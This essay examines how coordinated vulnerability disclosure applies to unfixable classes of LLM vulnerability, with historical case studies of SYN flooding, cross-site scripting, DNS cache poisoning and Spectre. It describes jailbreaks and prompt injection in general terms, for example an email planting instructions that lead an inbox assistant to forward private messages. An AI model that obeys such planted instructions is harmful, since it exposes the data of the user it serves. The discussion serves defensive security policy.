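# Disclosing new classes of LLM vulnerability before a fix exists

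## What disclosure normally relies on, and what an unfixed LLM vulnerability class lacks

A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break the rules a system's owners set. Software companies and outside researchers normally handle these weaknesses through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the product, the company prepares a fix, and both publish once users can install it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have weaknesses that don't fit this practice well. Attackers exploit them through the wording of the input, similar wording often works on several companies' products, and in many cases nobody knows how to fix the weakness. Someone who finds one still has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

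### From private report to patch

Suppose a researcher finds that the search box in a web-shop program lets any visitor read the customer database. If all goes well, the next steps follow the sequence in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988.

The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the program. The vendor's staff triage the report: they check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, and reply. Two to three business days is a reasonable time for that first reply, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and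 British agencies. The vendor then tells the researcher when it expects to have a patch, and she agrees to publish on the same day. Neither side discusses the flaw publicly before then, a period called the embargo. She may test the patch during the embargo, and towards the end the two sides exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices of which products have the flaw and what users should do about it. Companies that build on the vendor's product sometimes get the patch early. The advisories and the patch come out together on the agreed date.

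After publication, the flaw gets a record in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue with one number per flaw. The record can include a CWE entry (Common Weakness Enumeration), which names the kind of underlying mistake, and a CVSS string (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which encodes an estimate of the technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation. The record matters because many administrators learn that they have a problem from scanning software. Many scanners draw on the US National Vulnerability Database, which depends largely on CVE numbers, as a diagram in CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* shows. If a vendor ships a fix without a CVE number, the fix can go unnoticed. If the vendor also leaves the product's version number unchanged, nobody can easily tell a fixed machine from an exposed one.

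CERT/CC calls the disclosure sequence "very idealized". In practice, vendors sometimes stop replying or dispute that the flaw exists. Nearly every step still depends on the patch. The embargo runs until the patch is ready, and the advisory exists mostly to tell people how to get it. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases, from discovery to deployment, when the patch reaches running systems.

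### The deadlines

Without a deadline, a vendor could extend an embargo indefinitely, so those who report flaws set one. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline at 45 days after the initial report, after which CERT/CC publishes the vulnerability even if no patch or workaround exists. (In cases it coordinates, CERT/CC typically counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor.) CERT/CC shortens the period if the flaw is being actively exploited and lengthens it if the threat requires what it calls "hard changes", such as changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system.

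Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, initially allows more time. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to ship a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update (Willis, 2021). If the patch ships on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 77. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. Since July 2025, the team has also publicly named the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, a change that Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) noted with mixed feelings.

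If no patch arrives, the extra 30 days don't apply and the details are published on day 90. An unpatched flaw therefore becomes public sooner than one patched on day 83. This makes sense for an ordinary bug, because the vendor could have fixed it and the deadline gives them a reason to hurry. It makes much less sense when the vendor has no fix to work towards, because users and attackers both get the details while there is no patch to install.

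### Publishing when there is no remedy

CERT/CC is willing to publish before a patch exists, for practical reasons. In its experience, researchers who see no responsible outlet for a finding often feel they must go public to make the vendor act, and such disclosures often include working attack code. An embargo also doesn't bind anyone who did not agree to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that adversaries do not care about the vendor's schedule, and that anyone else who notices the flaw may publish it. CERT/CC has issued an advisory without a patch before. In 2004 it advised people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one. The advice was controversial, and in the web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC asks readers to imagine the modern equivalent, "use a different bank".

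Where exploitation could endanger lives or do severe economic harm, CERT/CC accepts that a finder may withhold a report indefinitely, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. This exception ends if there is evidence that adversaries know about the vulnerability or that it is being exploited. A jailbreak that reliably produced help with a weapon would seem to qualify. But the exception depends on the number of vulnerable systems falling over time. Developers often retire models within a year or so, but if the successor has the same weakness, replacing the model doesn't remove the vulnerability.

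Deciding how much detail to give is harder. CERT/CC wants an advisory to contain enough detail to get readers to act, since otherwise the disclosure has failed. It also warns against hinting at a vulnerability, because a skilled person who hears only that a feature has a flaw can often find it. A vendor with a patch can meet both demands fairly easily, because "install version 4.2" gets people to act and reveals little about the flaw. Without a patch, how well readers can protect themselves depends on how well they understand the weakness, and much of what helps them understand it will also help an attacker.

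Vendors can also work from an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. The current edition, ISO (2018), has had the status "to be revised" since September 2025. Its introduction, which the European edition ISO (2020) reprints, gives disclosure two purposes, fixing vulnerabilities and enabling "better-informed risk decisions". It also counts not knowing that a vulnerability exists as a risk factor in itself. In the standard, remediation is one element of an advisory, along with others such as the affected products, impact and severity. An advisory can inform risk decisions even without a patch. For example, a company that learns its email assistant can treat a stranger's message as an instruction may decide, the day the advisory appears, not to let the assistant send anything.

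### Class and instance, fix and mitigation

The search-box flaw is an instance of a familiar class, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. The web-shop program pastes the visitor's search text into its command, so if a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. The class is the general mistake of mixing a stranger's text into a command, which occurs in many unrelated programs.

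The vendor can fix the instance permanently by sending the database the command and the search text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Or the vendor can mitigate it, for example by rejecting searches that contain suspicious characters, or by giving the search function no access to customer records. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* uses the US Department of Defense's definitions, in which remediation removes the vulnerability, while mitigation lessens its impact without removing it. CERT/CC regards mitigation as at best a temporary measure until there is a fix. For LLMs, the term also has to cover measures that make an attack harder to carry out.

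Vulnerability classes also persist in ordinary software, as SQL injection has despite the repair of individual instances. The CISA guide asks developers who fix one flaw to look for others of the same class. For SQL injection, this work is tedious, but the method is known and each instance has a fix that holds. The LLM classes lack fixes that hold.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its safeguards should block. The attack targets the developer's policy on what the model may do, and any victims are usually people outside the conversation. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests instead of just one.

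In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is normally the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them when it reads that material on the user's behalf. For example, an assistant with access to an inbox might forward private messages because an incoming email contained instructions to do so.

Injections and jailbreaks differ just as much in who can do something about them. Many LLM products are built by a deployer, an organisation that uses a model another company developed. The deployer can limit the harm from an injection by removing the assistant's power to send email, making the user confirm each payment, or keeping an assistant that reads strangers' documents away from confidential files. The model is just as vulnerable as before, but a successful attack achieves less. With a jailbreak, the harm usually lies in the answer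 itself, so removing permissions doesn't help. A deployer can screen inputs and outputs or close an abusive account, but the attacker can then use the same technique on another product that runs on the same model. Usually only the developer can change the model's behaviour or the safeguards around it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't change the copies people already have.

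Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% address AI security, and that prompt injection was in scope far more often than jailbreaking (71% versus 27%). A vendor may have good reasons to handle jailbreaks elsewhere, and some send reports about harmful content to a separate channel. But under CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, once a vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act, the finder no longer has an implied obligation to that vendor and may publish. A refusal is therefore most likely to release the finder from the embargo when the flaw is a jailbreak, which only the developer can address.

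### Why a patch rarely comes

The most obvious obstacle is that instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text, which includes the developer's rules, the deployer's settings, the user's question and the text of any web page. Markers can label the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this is a learned tendency that no mechanism enforces. Sending commands and data separately fixed SQL injection, but current LLMs have no equally reliable way to do this. A model summarising a document has to read it closely, including any instructions hidden in it.

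Piao and colleagues contrast traditional programs, which consist of deterministic instructions written by people, with AI systems that run on probabilistic rules learned from data. They treat it as an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, and testing a repair becomes a matter of statistics. If a change cuts an attack's success rate to 2% per attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, or about 87% for a hundred attempts. The developer could truthfully report an enormous improvement that would barely hinder an attacker willing to keep trying.

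Developers can retrain the model, and sometimes do, but this is slow compared with editing a few lines of code, and the effects are hard to confine. Training a model to refuse one thing may make it refuse similar harmless things, so the developer has to test the whole model again. A filter, which is a separate program that inspects the input or output and blocks what it recognises, is quicker to update and is the nearest thing to a patch in this field. It works best on forms of attack that its makers already know. A reworded variant may pass, and a filter strict enough to catch every variant would also block a good deal of legitimate use. The filter therefore closes an instance of the vulnerability but leaves the class open.

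Some people in the field reject the idea that any of this makes AI flaws special. On the outcome-oriented view that Piao and colleagues describe, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or an LLM. That view seems right about whether a vendor should accept the report, but it does not help much once the vendor has accepted it and has to set a date for the patch.

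### A process without its last step

CERT/CC met an early form of this problem in VU#425163, an advisory on machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, can be fooled by deliberately altered inputs. CERT/CC had no obvious party to coordinate with, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed anything and there was no list of the products that used it. The guide acknowledges that the traditional model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit at least some AI flaws.

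An LLM vulnerability class is easier to disclose in one respect, because a fairly small number of developers make the most widely used models and a finder can look them up. She must still write to each of them herself, because *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. The deployers are far more numerous and mostly unknown to her. CERT/CC advises shortening the embargo when many parties are involved, because each added party makes a leak more likely. The CISA guide adds that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk when malicious actors may find the flaw independently. But a short embargo is comfortable only if vendors can finish some protective work before it ends.

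Vulnerability catalogues also help less than usual. A CVE number identifies a specific flaw, which scanners match to versions of a product. A weakness shared by many models, past and future, has no last affected version. CWE can include a description of the class, but an administrator can't tell from a new CWE entry which of her systems are affected.

Finders, vendors and coordinators have had to decide since the 1990s what to publish, when and to whom if the last step of the process may never come. They have answered in quite different ways.

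## Two early internet advisories without a patch: SYN flooding and cross-site scripting

In September 1996 CERT/CC published a warning about SYN flooding, an attack for which it had no complete solution. In February 2000 it published another about cross-site scripting, a weakness that no vendor could patch. Both were classes of vulnerability. SYN flooding came from the design of TCP, a protocol that nearly every networked computer used, and cross-site scripting came from a habit that web programmers shared.

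### How a SYN flood works

Computers open most internet connections, including those for web pages and email, with three short messages under a protocol called TCP. The client sends a request, called a SYN. The server answers with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. Between the second message and the third, the server has to store a record of the half-open connection, and it has space for only a limited number. An attacker can use up that space by sending SYNs with forged return addresses. The server's SYN-ACKs go to machines that don't exist or don't reply, so no ACK comes back, and the server starts refusing connections from real clients.

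This takes little traffic. *TCP SYN Flooding Attacks and Common Mitigations* (Eddy, 2007) puts the typical default limit at between half a dozen and several dozen half-open connections, and some systems kept each one for 75 seconds. If the server drops them sooner, the attacker only has to send packets proportionately faster.

Eddy reports that Bill Cheswick and Steve Bellovin had discovered the weakness by 1994. They wrote a paragraph about it for their book on firewalls and then took the paragraph out. Nobody developed a countermeasure in the next two years. Another security textbook did describe the attack, with the comment "There is little you can do in these situations". Bernstein quotes this passage on his web page *SYN cookies* and says that experts generally thought the problem was insoluble.

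### The magazines and Panix

In the summer of 1996 two hacker magazines, *2600* and *Phrack*, printed working attack code. Time's *PANIX ATTACK* described the *Phrack* program as menu-driven and usable by anyone with internet access. The program's 23-year-old author, who called himself daemon9, wrote that "Someone had to do it". In an article that *Phrack* reprinted, he defended publication as a necessary evil, arguing that nobody would have read a white paper or fixed the hole.

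On 6 September someone began flooding Panix, a New York internet provider with about 6,000 customers. Up to 210 bogus requests arrived each second, and the mail servers went down first. Nearly a week later, the Associated Press reported in *Hacker Exposes Weakness of Net Construction*, published in the Los Angeles Times, that the company might not survive. Panix was the first victim to go public. Dozens of other companies then acknowledged similar attacks, according to Time.

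Panix depended heavily on other companies because the forged addresses hid the attacker, and only the carriers that passed the traffic along could trace it. In *SYN floods*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Freedman (1996) wrote that the carrier MCI had been very cooperative, while Sprint said it had no time or energy to help, although Panix was its customer. In *New Denial of Service Attack on Panix*, on the same list, England (1996) argued that Panix could do nothing to stop the attack on its own, but that providers could all check return addresses where traffic first entered their networks. He was a little too pessimistic about Panix, since about three hours later Metzger (1996) reported in the same discussion that hardening the core of its operating systems had eased the problem, and that the attacks had subsided.

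### What CERT could offer

CERT published advisory CA-1996-21, *TCP SYN Flooding and IP Spoofing Attacks* (1996), on 19 September, thirteen days after the attack on Panix began. In the opening paragraph, CERT warned that attackers were already using the published code and that there was "as yet, no complete solution for this problem". It then explained the mechanism in full, with a diagram of the three messages, but did not reprint the code.

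CERT urged internet providers to set their routers to discard outgoing packets whose return addresses could not be genuine. It acknowledged that these filters would stop a provider's customers from attacking other people but would not protect those customers from attack. It told customers to ask their providers whether the filters were in place. It gave server operators a command for checking whether an attack was under way, since the machine might otherwise seem normal, and advised them to install hardened operating systems when vendors released them.

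The filtering advice was sound, but providers who followed it did work that mostly benefited others. Eleven years later, Eddy still considered worldwide filtering "neither guaranteed nor likely". Defences that server owners could install on their own were more successful.

### SYN cookies

The best-known of these defences came from D. J. Bernstein, who described it publicly three days before CERT's advisory. Bernstein (1996), in *SYN Flooding [info]* first showed why a popular suggestion, deleting old half-open connections to make room for new ones, could not work. If 1,000 requests arrive in ten seconds and the server can store only 10, at most 1% of the people trying to connect will get through, whichever 10 it keeps.

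Bernstein proposed that the server store no unconfirmed connections. TCP already requires the server to put a sequence number in its reply. In his scheme, the server computes this number from the details of the request and a secret key. A real client's confirmation refers back to the number, so the server can repeat the calculation to check it, and only then set aside memory for the connection. An attacker using a forged address never sees the reply, and Bernstein put the chance of guessing the number at about one in a billion. These numbers became known as SYN cookies.

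A first implementation was soon available for download, as Weisberg (1996) announced on 3 October in another message about the attack on Panix. Bernstein dates the Linux version to February 1997. A server using SYN cookies has to give up some optional TCP features, but the scheme needed no change to the protocol and no cooperation from other networks. SYN cookies come close to a fix for a server that runs them. TCP itself still had the weakness, and when Eddy wrote in 2007, the internet's standards body had not standardised any of the defences.

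Vendors had seemed slow at first. On 17 September Scharf (1996), in the network operators' discussion of Panix, called their response "woefully inadequate" and suggested that journalists press them. CERT's revision history shows that it added patches from BSDI, a maker of server software, three weeks later, on 8 October, and a pointer to a Sun bulletin on 10 October. IBM's patches followed in December, and the notice had an entry for Hewlett-Packard by 2 January 1997.

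It is hard to say how much of this the advisory caused. Bernstein's idea and Panix's own repairs came before it, and national newspapers were already covering the attack. CERT gave providers common instructions and administrators one list of patches, which it kept adding to for four years. But it never changed the opening, and the first paragraph of the last revision, in November 2000, still contained the warning that there was no complete solution. SYN cookies were described much further down, in the Linux entry, so an administrator who read only the top of the notice would have missed the most useful information in it.

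### Cross-site scripting

The second class concerns websites that repeat what a visitor has typed. Suppose a shopper searches an online shop for "banana" and gets a page with the message that "banana" could not be found. If the shop's program copies the search text into the page without checking it, an attacker can write a link whose search text is a script, a small program that the browser runs. When the shopper follows the link, the shop's site returns a page containing the script, and her browser runs it as if the shop had written it. The script can then read the page or send the attacker her cookie, a small file by which the site recognises her.

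Microsoft's engineers began researching cross-site scripting in mid-December 1999, chose its name in January and published jointly with CERT in early February (Microsoft, *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!*, 2009). They therefore kept the work private for about seven weeks. Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000) called it "a new class of security attack" that affected every web server and browser on the market.

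No single vendor could patch cross-site scripting, and Microsoft's Q&A *Cross-Site Scripting* explains why. The maker of the server software can't strip out all script, because what counts as script depends on the visitor's browser, which may support other scripting languages or character sets. The maker of the browser can't block the attacker's script, because all the script on the page comes from the same server and looks equally legitimate. Only the person who wrote the search page knows that the box should contain, say, only letters and numbers. Vendors could fix particular instances, such as an error page that came with their server software and repeated the visitor's input, but whoever had written each website had to fix the rest.

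### Advice for developers and for users

In advisory CA-2000-02, CERT (2000) addressed these two groups separately. It told developers to rebuild their pages so that only explicitly allowed characters could appear in them, to check the text as the program generated the page, and to declare the page's character set. It warned that only deleting characters known to be dangerous would leave several risks. Developers who followed the advice thoroughly could fix their own sites, and CERT published a companion guide with more specific instructions, *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*.

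CERT offered users only mitigations and admitted that none was complete. Users could turn off scripting in the browser, which gave the most protection but disabled features many people needed. Or they could leave scripting on and be selective about how they first reached a site, by typing the address or using a bookmark instead of following a link. CERT explained which option was safer and the drawbacks of each, but said it could not quantify the difference in risk. It left the choice to users, who knew better than CERT how much they needed scripting.

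Some readers did not see the danger. The day after publication, Shockro (2000), in a message titled *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, asked a security mailing list to confirm that there was "nothing seriously harmful about this". CERT had described the possible harm at length, but its examples contained the words "malicious code" where a real script would go. An example with a working but harmless script might have persuaded more people, though it would also have saved attackers a little effort.

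### Whether attackers already knew

CERT wrote that it had received no reports of malicious exploitation. Two days later, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, listed as a public misconception the idea that hackers had never exploited the problem. Hackers had long known about methods within the advisory's scope and had already used them against Hotmail and eBay.

The two sides probably disagree because they were counting different things. Discussion sites and web-based email services had long guarded against a related attack, in which someone posts a message containing script and other people's browsers run it. Microsoft had named the version that works through a link, and it noted in 2009 that the term had since expanded to cover more. Attackers clearly had the older version, but it is unclear how many had the link-based one before February 2000.

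### The class twenty-five years later

Attackers later used cross-site scripting against some very large sites. Wikipedia's article *Cross-site scripting*, as of January 2013, names Twitter, Facebook, MySpace and Orkut among those affected. In a 2009 post marking the birthday of cross-site scripting, Microsoft hoped this class of vulnerability would be eliminated within ten years.

That has not happened, even at Microsoft. *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports that Microsoft handled more than 970 cases of cross-site scripting between January 2024 and mid-2025, or over 50 a month. In the year to July 2025, cross-site scripting made up 15% of the cases Microsoft rated important or critical, and the company paid researchers $912,300 for reporting such flaws. These figures come from one very large company that pays people to find such flaws, so they don't show what share of websites have them.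 Microsoft still finds cross-site scripting in newly built applications, even though modern programming frameworks escape text automatically, meaning that they convert it so the browser displays it instead of running it.

The response to SYN flooding went better largely because fewer people had to act. Once a handful of operating-system makers had built in a defence, every server that ran their systems could use it. But anyone who writes a new web page can introduce a cross-site scripting flaw, and many of the people writing pages today were children when CERT published its advice.

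### Did the notices help attackers?

Critics of such publications have long complained that they teach attacks to people who could not have worked them out themselves. Johnathan Meehan made a narrower complaint about *2600* in a message that Mixter (2000) quoted on a security mailing list. He thought it was wrong to publish source code, but he did not object to describing an attack in rough technical terms, since a reader who worked out the rest would learn something.

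The events of 1996 fit his distinction fairly well. A textbook had described SYN flooding without any recorded wave of attacks, but the wave came within about two months of the code's publication. In *Understanding and Defending Against SYN Attacks*, Rosen, the owner of Panix, wrote that experts had known of the possibility for over a decade, and that publication put the attack within reach of anyone who could run the program. The link between the published code and the attack on Panix is less certain. Investigators suspected the magazine articles, but Metzger wrote in his first report of the attack, *SYN floods* (1996), that the flood came from random return addresses, whereas Eddy notes that the *Phrack* code used a single one. The attacker may have used the program from *2600*, or altered one of the two programs.

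None of this counts against CERT, which published after the code was circulating and the attacks had begun. Many administrators first learned from the notice what was happening to them, while attackers learned almost nothing new from it.

The magazines' decision to publish the attack code is more defensible than it may seem. Tersian (1996), writing to the network operators that autumn, argued that without publication a few people would have had the code anyway, and their victims would not have understood what was happening. Two years of discretion after 1994 had also failed to produce a defence, and a good one emerged after ten days of public crisis. Bernstein's scheme relied on a one-way hash, a standard cryptographic tool, so someone could probably have thought of it earlier if more people had been working on the problem. But a detailed public description with no code might have attracted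 the same engineers without shutting down anyone's mail. Nobody tried that, so daemon9's claim that a white paper would have achieved nothing remains untested.

The charge against CERT is harder to dismiss for cross-site scripting. The advisory told everyone at once how the attack works through a link, when CERT knew of no attacks and most websites were still exposed. Some attackers very likely learned from it, but nobody seems to have counted attacks before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, waiting longer would not have helped much. Microsoft and CERT had privately briefed a few makers of servers and browsers, but the developers of nearly every interactive website also had to change their code, and CERT could not warn them all without attackers reading the warning too.

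## Two embargoes on design flaws: DNS cache poisoning in 2008 and Spectre in 2018

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a design flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS). The makers of DNS software had to act first, and there were few enough of them to warn privately. CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors, who kept the flaw secret until they had patches to release. Ten years later, processor makers tried to do the same with Meltdown and Spectre, but they told fewer people and managed the embargo less well.

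### A forged answer in the cache

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When someone types a bank's name into a browser, the computer asks a resolver, a server that the internet provider usually runs. The resolver gets the address from other DNS servers and stores it temporarily in its cache so that it can answer later requests immediately. If a forged answer arrives before the real one and the resolver accepts it, the resolver sends everyone who asks for the bank's address to the attacker's site until the entry expires. By 2008, specialists had known about this attack, called cache poisoning, for years.

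DNS resolvers protected themselves against forged answers mainly by attaching a number between 0 and 65,535 to each question and ignoring any answer that did not repeat it. An attacker could guess the number, but after a wrong guess the real answer would arrive and stay in the cache, perhaps for a day, and the attacker could not try again until it expired. At that rate an attack would take years. Kaminsky (2009) explained in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure* that he had found many ways around the wait, and that without it the attack took seconds.

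The vendors' remedy was source port randomisation. Most resolvers had picked one numbered port at startup and sent every question from it. A patched resolver picks a new port at random for each question, so the attacker has to guess the port as well as the transaction number. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), CERT's case study of the episode, puts the number of usable ports at about 2¹⁴, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to about 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. D. J. Bernstein had recommended random ports years earlier, and his own DNS software withstood the attack, as *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008) acknowledges.

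Source port randomisation only mitigates cache poisoning. The CERT Coordination Center said in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) that such measures "cannot completely prevent cache poisoning" unless the protocol itself changes. ISC, which makes the most popular DNS server, said in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008) that the only full solution was DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers. A month after the patches came out, a concentrated attack got past the new defence in ten hours. Vixie (2008) told a disheartened network operator that theory had predicted this. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, also warned that firewalls and routers that rewrite port numbers could make the patch less effective.

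### Fourteen weeks of preparation

According to Faber, CERT first heard of the flaw on 19 March 2008. On 31 March, engineers met at Microsoft's offices, where they heard the details and discussed a remedy and a date for the patches. CERT/CC then had to find out who else had written their own DNS software. It first sent vendors a message asking about this without giving details of the flaw, then sent a second with the technical explanation and the timetable.

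The vendors learned of the DNS flaw at different times. According to the CERT Coordination Center's note, Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu heard on 21 April, Apple and Debian on 5 May, and Gentoo, a smaller Linux project, on 6 June. That gave Hewlett-Packard 78 days to prepare and Gentoo 32.

Almost all of the companies released their patches on 8 July. According to *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (Rich, 2008), they had agreed on a single day so that nobody could work out the flaw from one company's patch while another company's customers were still waiting for theirs. Random ports also revealed little about the flaw, because they protect against many kinds of forgery. In a blog post that CircleID reprinted as *An Astonishing Collaboration*, Kaminsky called the remedy a "sledgehammer" that removed opportunities for attack without necessarily showing why.

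Kaminsky planned to publish the details at a conference in early August. He said other researchers were free to look for the flaw, but asked them to keep their guesses off public forums for "about thirty days". Anyone who worked it out and told him privately could join him on stage.

Administrators could do a lot to protect their resolvers without knowing how the attack worked. The CERT/CC note listed the products that had patches, and advised those who couldn't patch to stop their resolvers answering queries from untrusted sources. By 11 July they could also use a public test to check whether their resolver's ports were random.

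### Thirteen days

Some people objected to acting on trust. One complained on a mailing list that those who advise management can't simply tell executives to "trust Dan". Vixie (2008) replied in *Re: Speculation*, asking whether the critic would have preferred the full attack on day one, when criminals could have used it before he had time to patch.

The security researcher Halvar Flake had a better objection. He supported the private work with vendors and withholding details, but he thought the ban on speculation gave administrators no extra time. In *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008), he supposed that someone with some security background and little knowledge of DNS would need N days to find the flaw, and that a clever criminal with money at stake might need a quarter of that. If researchers don't guess in public, nobody learns what N is. It could be four, in which case the criminal would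 have the flaw after one day while administrators thought they had a month.

Flake then offered his own guess, which was largely right, although his preparation had been a few minutes every other evening with a beginner's text on DNS. A researcher at Matasano Security who already knew the details published a confirmation a few hours later, on 21 July, 13 days after the patches came out. The company withdrew it and apologised, as TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs* reported, but others had already copied it.

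Working attack code appeared on 23 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. One of them poisoned an AT&T server and affected the person who wrote the first published attack code, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers.

The confirmation did some damage, since readers could not otherwise have known that Flake's guess was good, but the secret was unlikely to last the full month anyway. Kaminsky later said that the first outsider to find the flaw had needed about two days, and that the idea of a patch nobody could reverse-engineer was "officially discredited". Bruce Schneier wrote in *The DNS Vulnerability*, on Schneier on Security, that he was surprised the secret had lasted as long as it did, given how many people knew.

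### What the delay bought

Several people measured how quickly the patches spread, and their results differ widely. Faber found that 70% of the home users' machines he observed were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend. A second group, which he called enclave servers, improved more slowly. Its vulnerable share started at 62%, fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and then about 8 a week, and levelled off at 25% after a month. VentureBeat reported that among people who tested their resolvers on Kaminsky's website, the unprotected share fell from 86% in the first days to just over half in late July. Those visitors cared enough to check, so they were probably better protected than most.

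The Austrian figures were worse. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) used logs from a server for Austria's .at domain, which showed the source port of every query from Austrian resolvers. On 21 July, the day of the leak, 66% of the busy resolvers were still unpatched. Larger resolvers were somewhat more likely to be patched, so unpatched resolvers sent about half of all queries.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the secrecy achieved. Attack code appeared two days after the details, and confirmed attacks came nine days after them. If Kaminsky had published everything on 8 July and attackers had worked at the same speed, the first attacks would have come around 17 July instead of 30 July. With patching rising by 8 percentage points a week, the 13-day delay allowed about 15 more servers in every hundred to be patched before the attacks began. That seems worth a month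 of secrecy, though it is well short of what Kaminsky wanted. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough, because most people who were going to patch had done so by then. The rest would have been exposed whenever the details came out. In November, Prince (2008) reported in *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* that about a quarter of servers still didn't randomise their ports.

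Schneier thought the leak made people who had put off patching rush to do it. If so, the rush hardly shows in the Austrian data. Lendl (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, updated the study with figures up to 27 July and found that the unpatched share of busy resolvers had fallen only from 66% to 62%. His method counted a server as patched only after it had behaved like a patched server for several days, so it would have missed some late repairs. But publishing an attack clearly doesn't make everyone install the patch.

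Kaminsky had expected half of all servers to be patched after a year. By his count, about two-thirds were patched after a month, and the share was higher when counting users instead of servers.

### Processors that guess

The second flaw, Spectre, was in hardware. A processor can carry out hundreds of steps in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and starts that work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

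Data that the processor fetched while guessing stays in a small, fast memory, also called a cache, even after the processor discards the guess. Later reads of the same data are therefore quicker. By timing its own reads, a malicious program can work out what the discarded steps accessed, and from that infer data it has no permission to see, such as another program's passwords.

Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. Operating-system makers could block it by separating that memory more strictly from the memory programs use. Spectre made the processor mispredict what another program would do next, in a way that exposed that program's data. It affected nearly all modern high-performance processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and no software update could remove it.

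### Seven months, and six days short

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Under its usual 90-day deadline, the team would have published the details at the end of August. Google extended the deadline, eventually to 9 January 2018, while the companies prepared changes to processors' internal code, operating systems, browsers and cloud services.

Three teams found Meltdown independently, and Horn and a group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher each found Spectre. All of them reported the flaws responsibly, but a hostile team could have found them too, given that several honest teams did so within months of one another.

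The secret came out through the repairs. Linux developers work in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a large, only partly explained change to how the system separates its memory from that of ordinary programs. In a public message on 26 December, an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD processors from the change, explaining that these did not allow a certain kind of speculative memory access. That was a strong hint about what was wrong with Intel's processors. The Register, a technology news site, reported the outlines on 2 January, and the next day a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced the attack. Google and the other companies published that day, six days early.

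### Who was left out

Intel and its partners had told the largest cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and some makers of commercial Linux systems about the flaws. The developers of FreeBSD, a smaller operating system, were told only in late December. OpenBSD's developers were not told, and its founder, Theo de Raadt, called the process selective disclosure. Smaller cloud providers such as Scaleway and Packet found out from the news. They were especially exposed because they run different customers' programs on the same processor. They set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

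Even those who knew about the flaws could not always help one another. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, complained later in 2018 that Intel had kept the Linux companies apart, so they prepared separate fixes for the same problem. Some fixes were also poor. On 22 January 2018, Intel asked customers to stop installing its update for one form of Spectre because it was making computers restart unexpectedly. The update was unreliable even after seven months of secrecy, perhaps partly because so few people could test it.

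CERT/CC was left out too. Its first note on the flaws, published on 3 January, gave only the fix, which was to replace the processor. This was correct in that software could not completely remove a flaw in the hardware, but administrators could not follow the advice because there was no unaffected equivalent to buy. Within days CERT/CC revised the note to recommend a mitigation, which was to install updates, and warned that these could slow systems down. In 2008 CERT/CC had known for months what vendors were preparing, so it could publish useful advice on the first day.

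### The complaint in Congress

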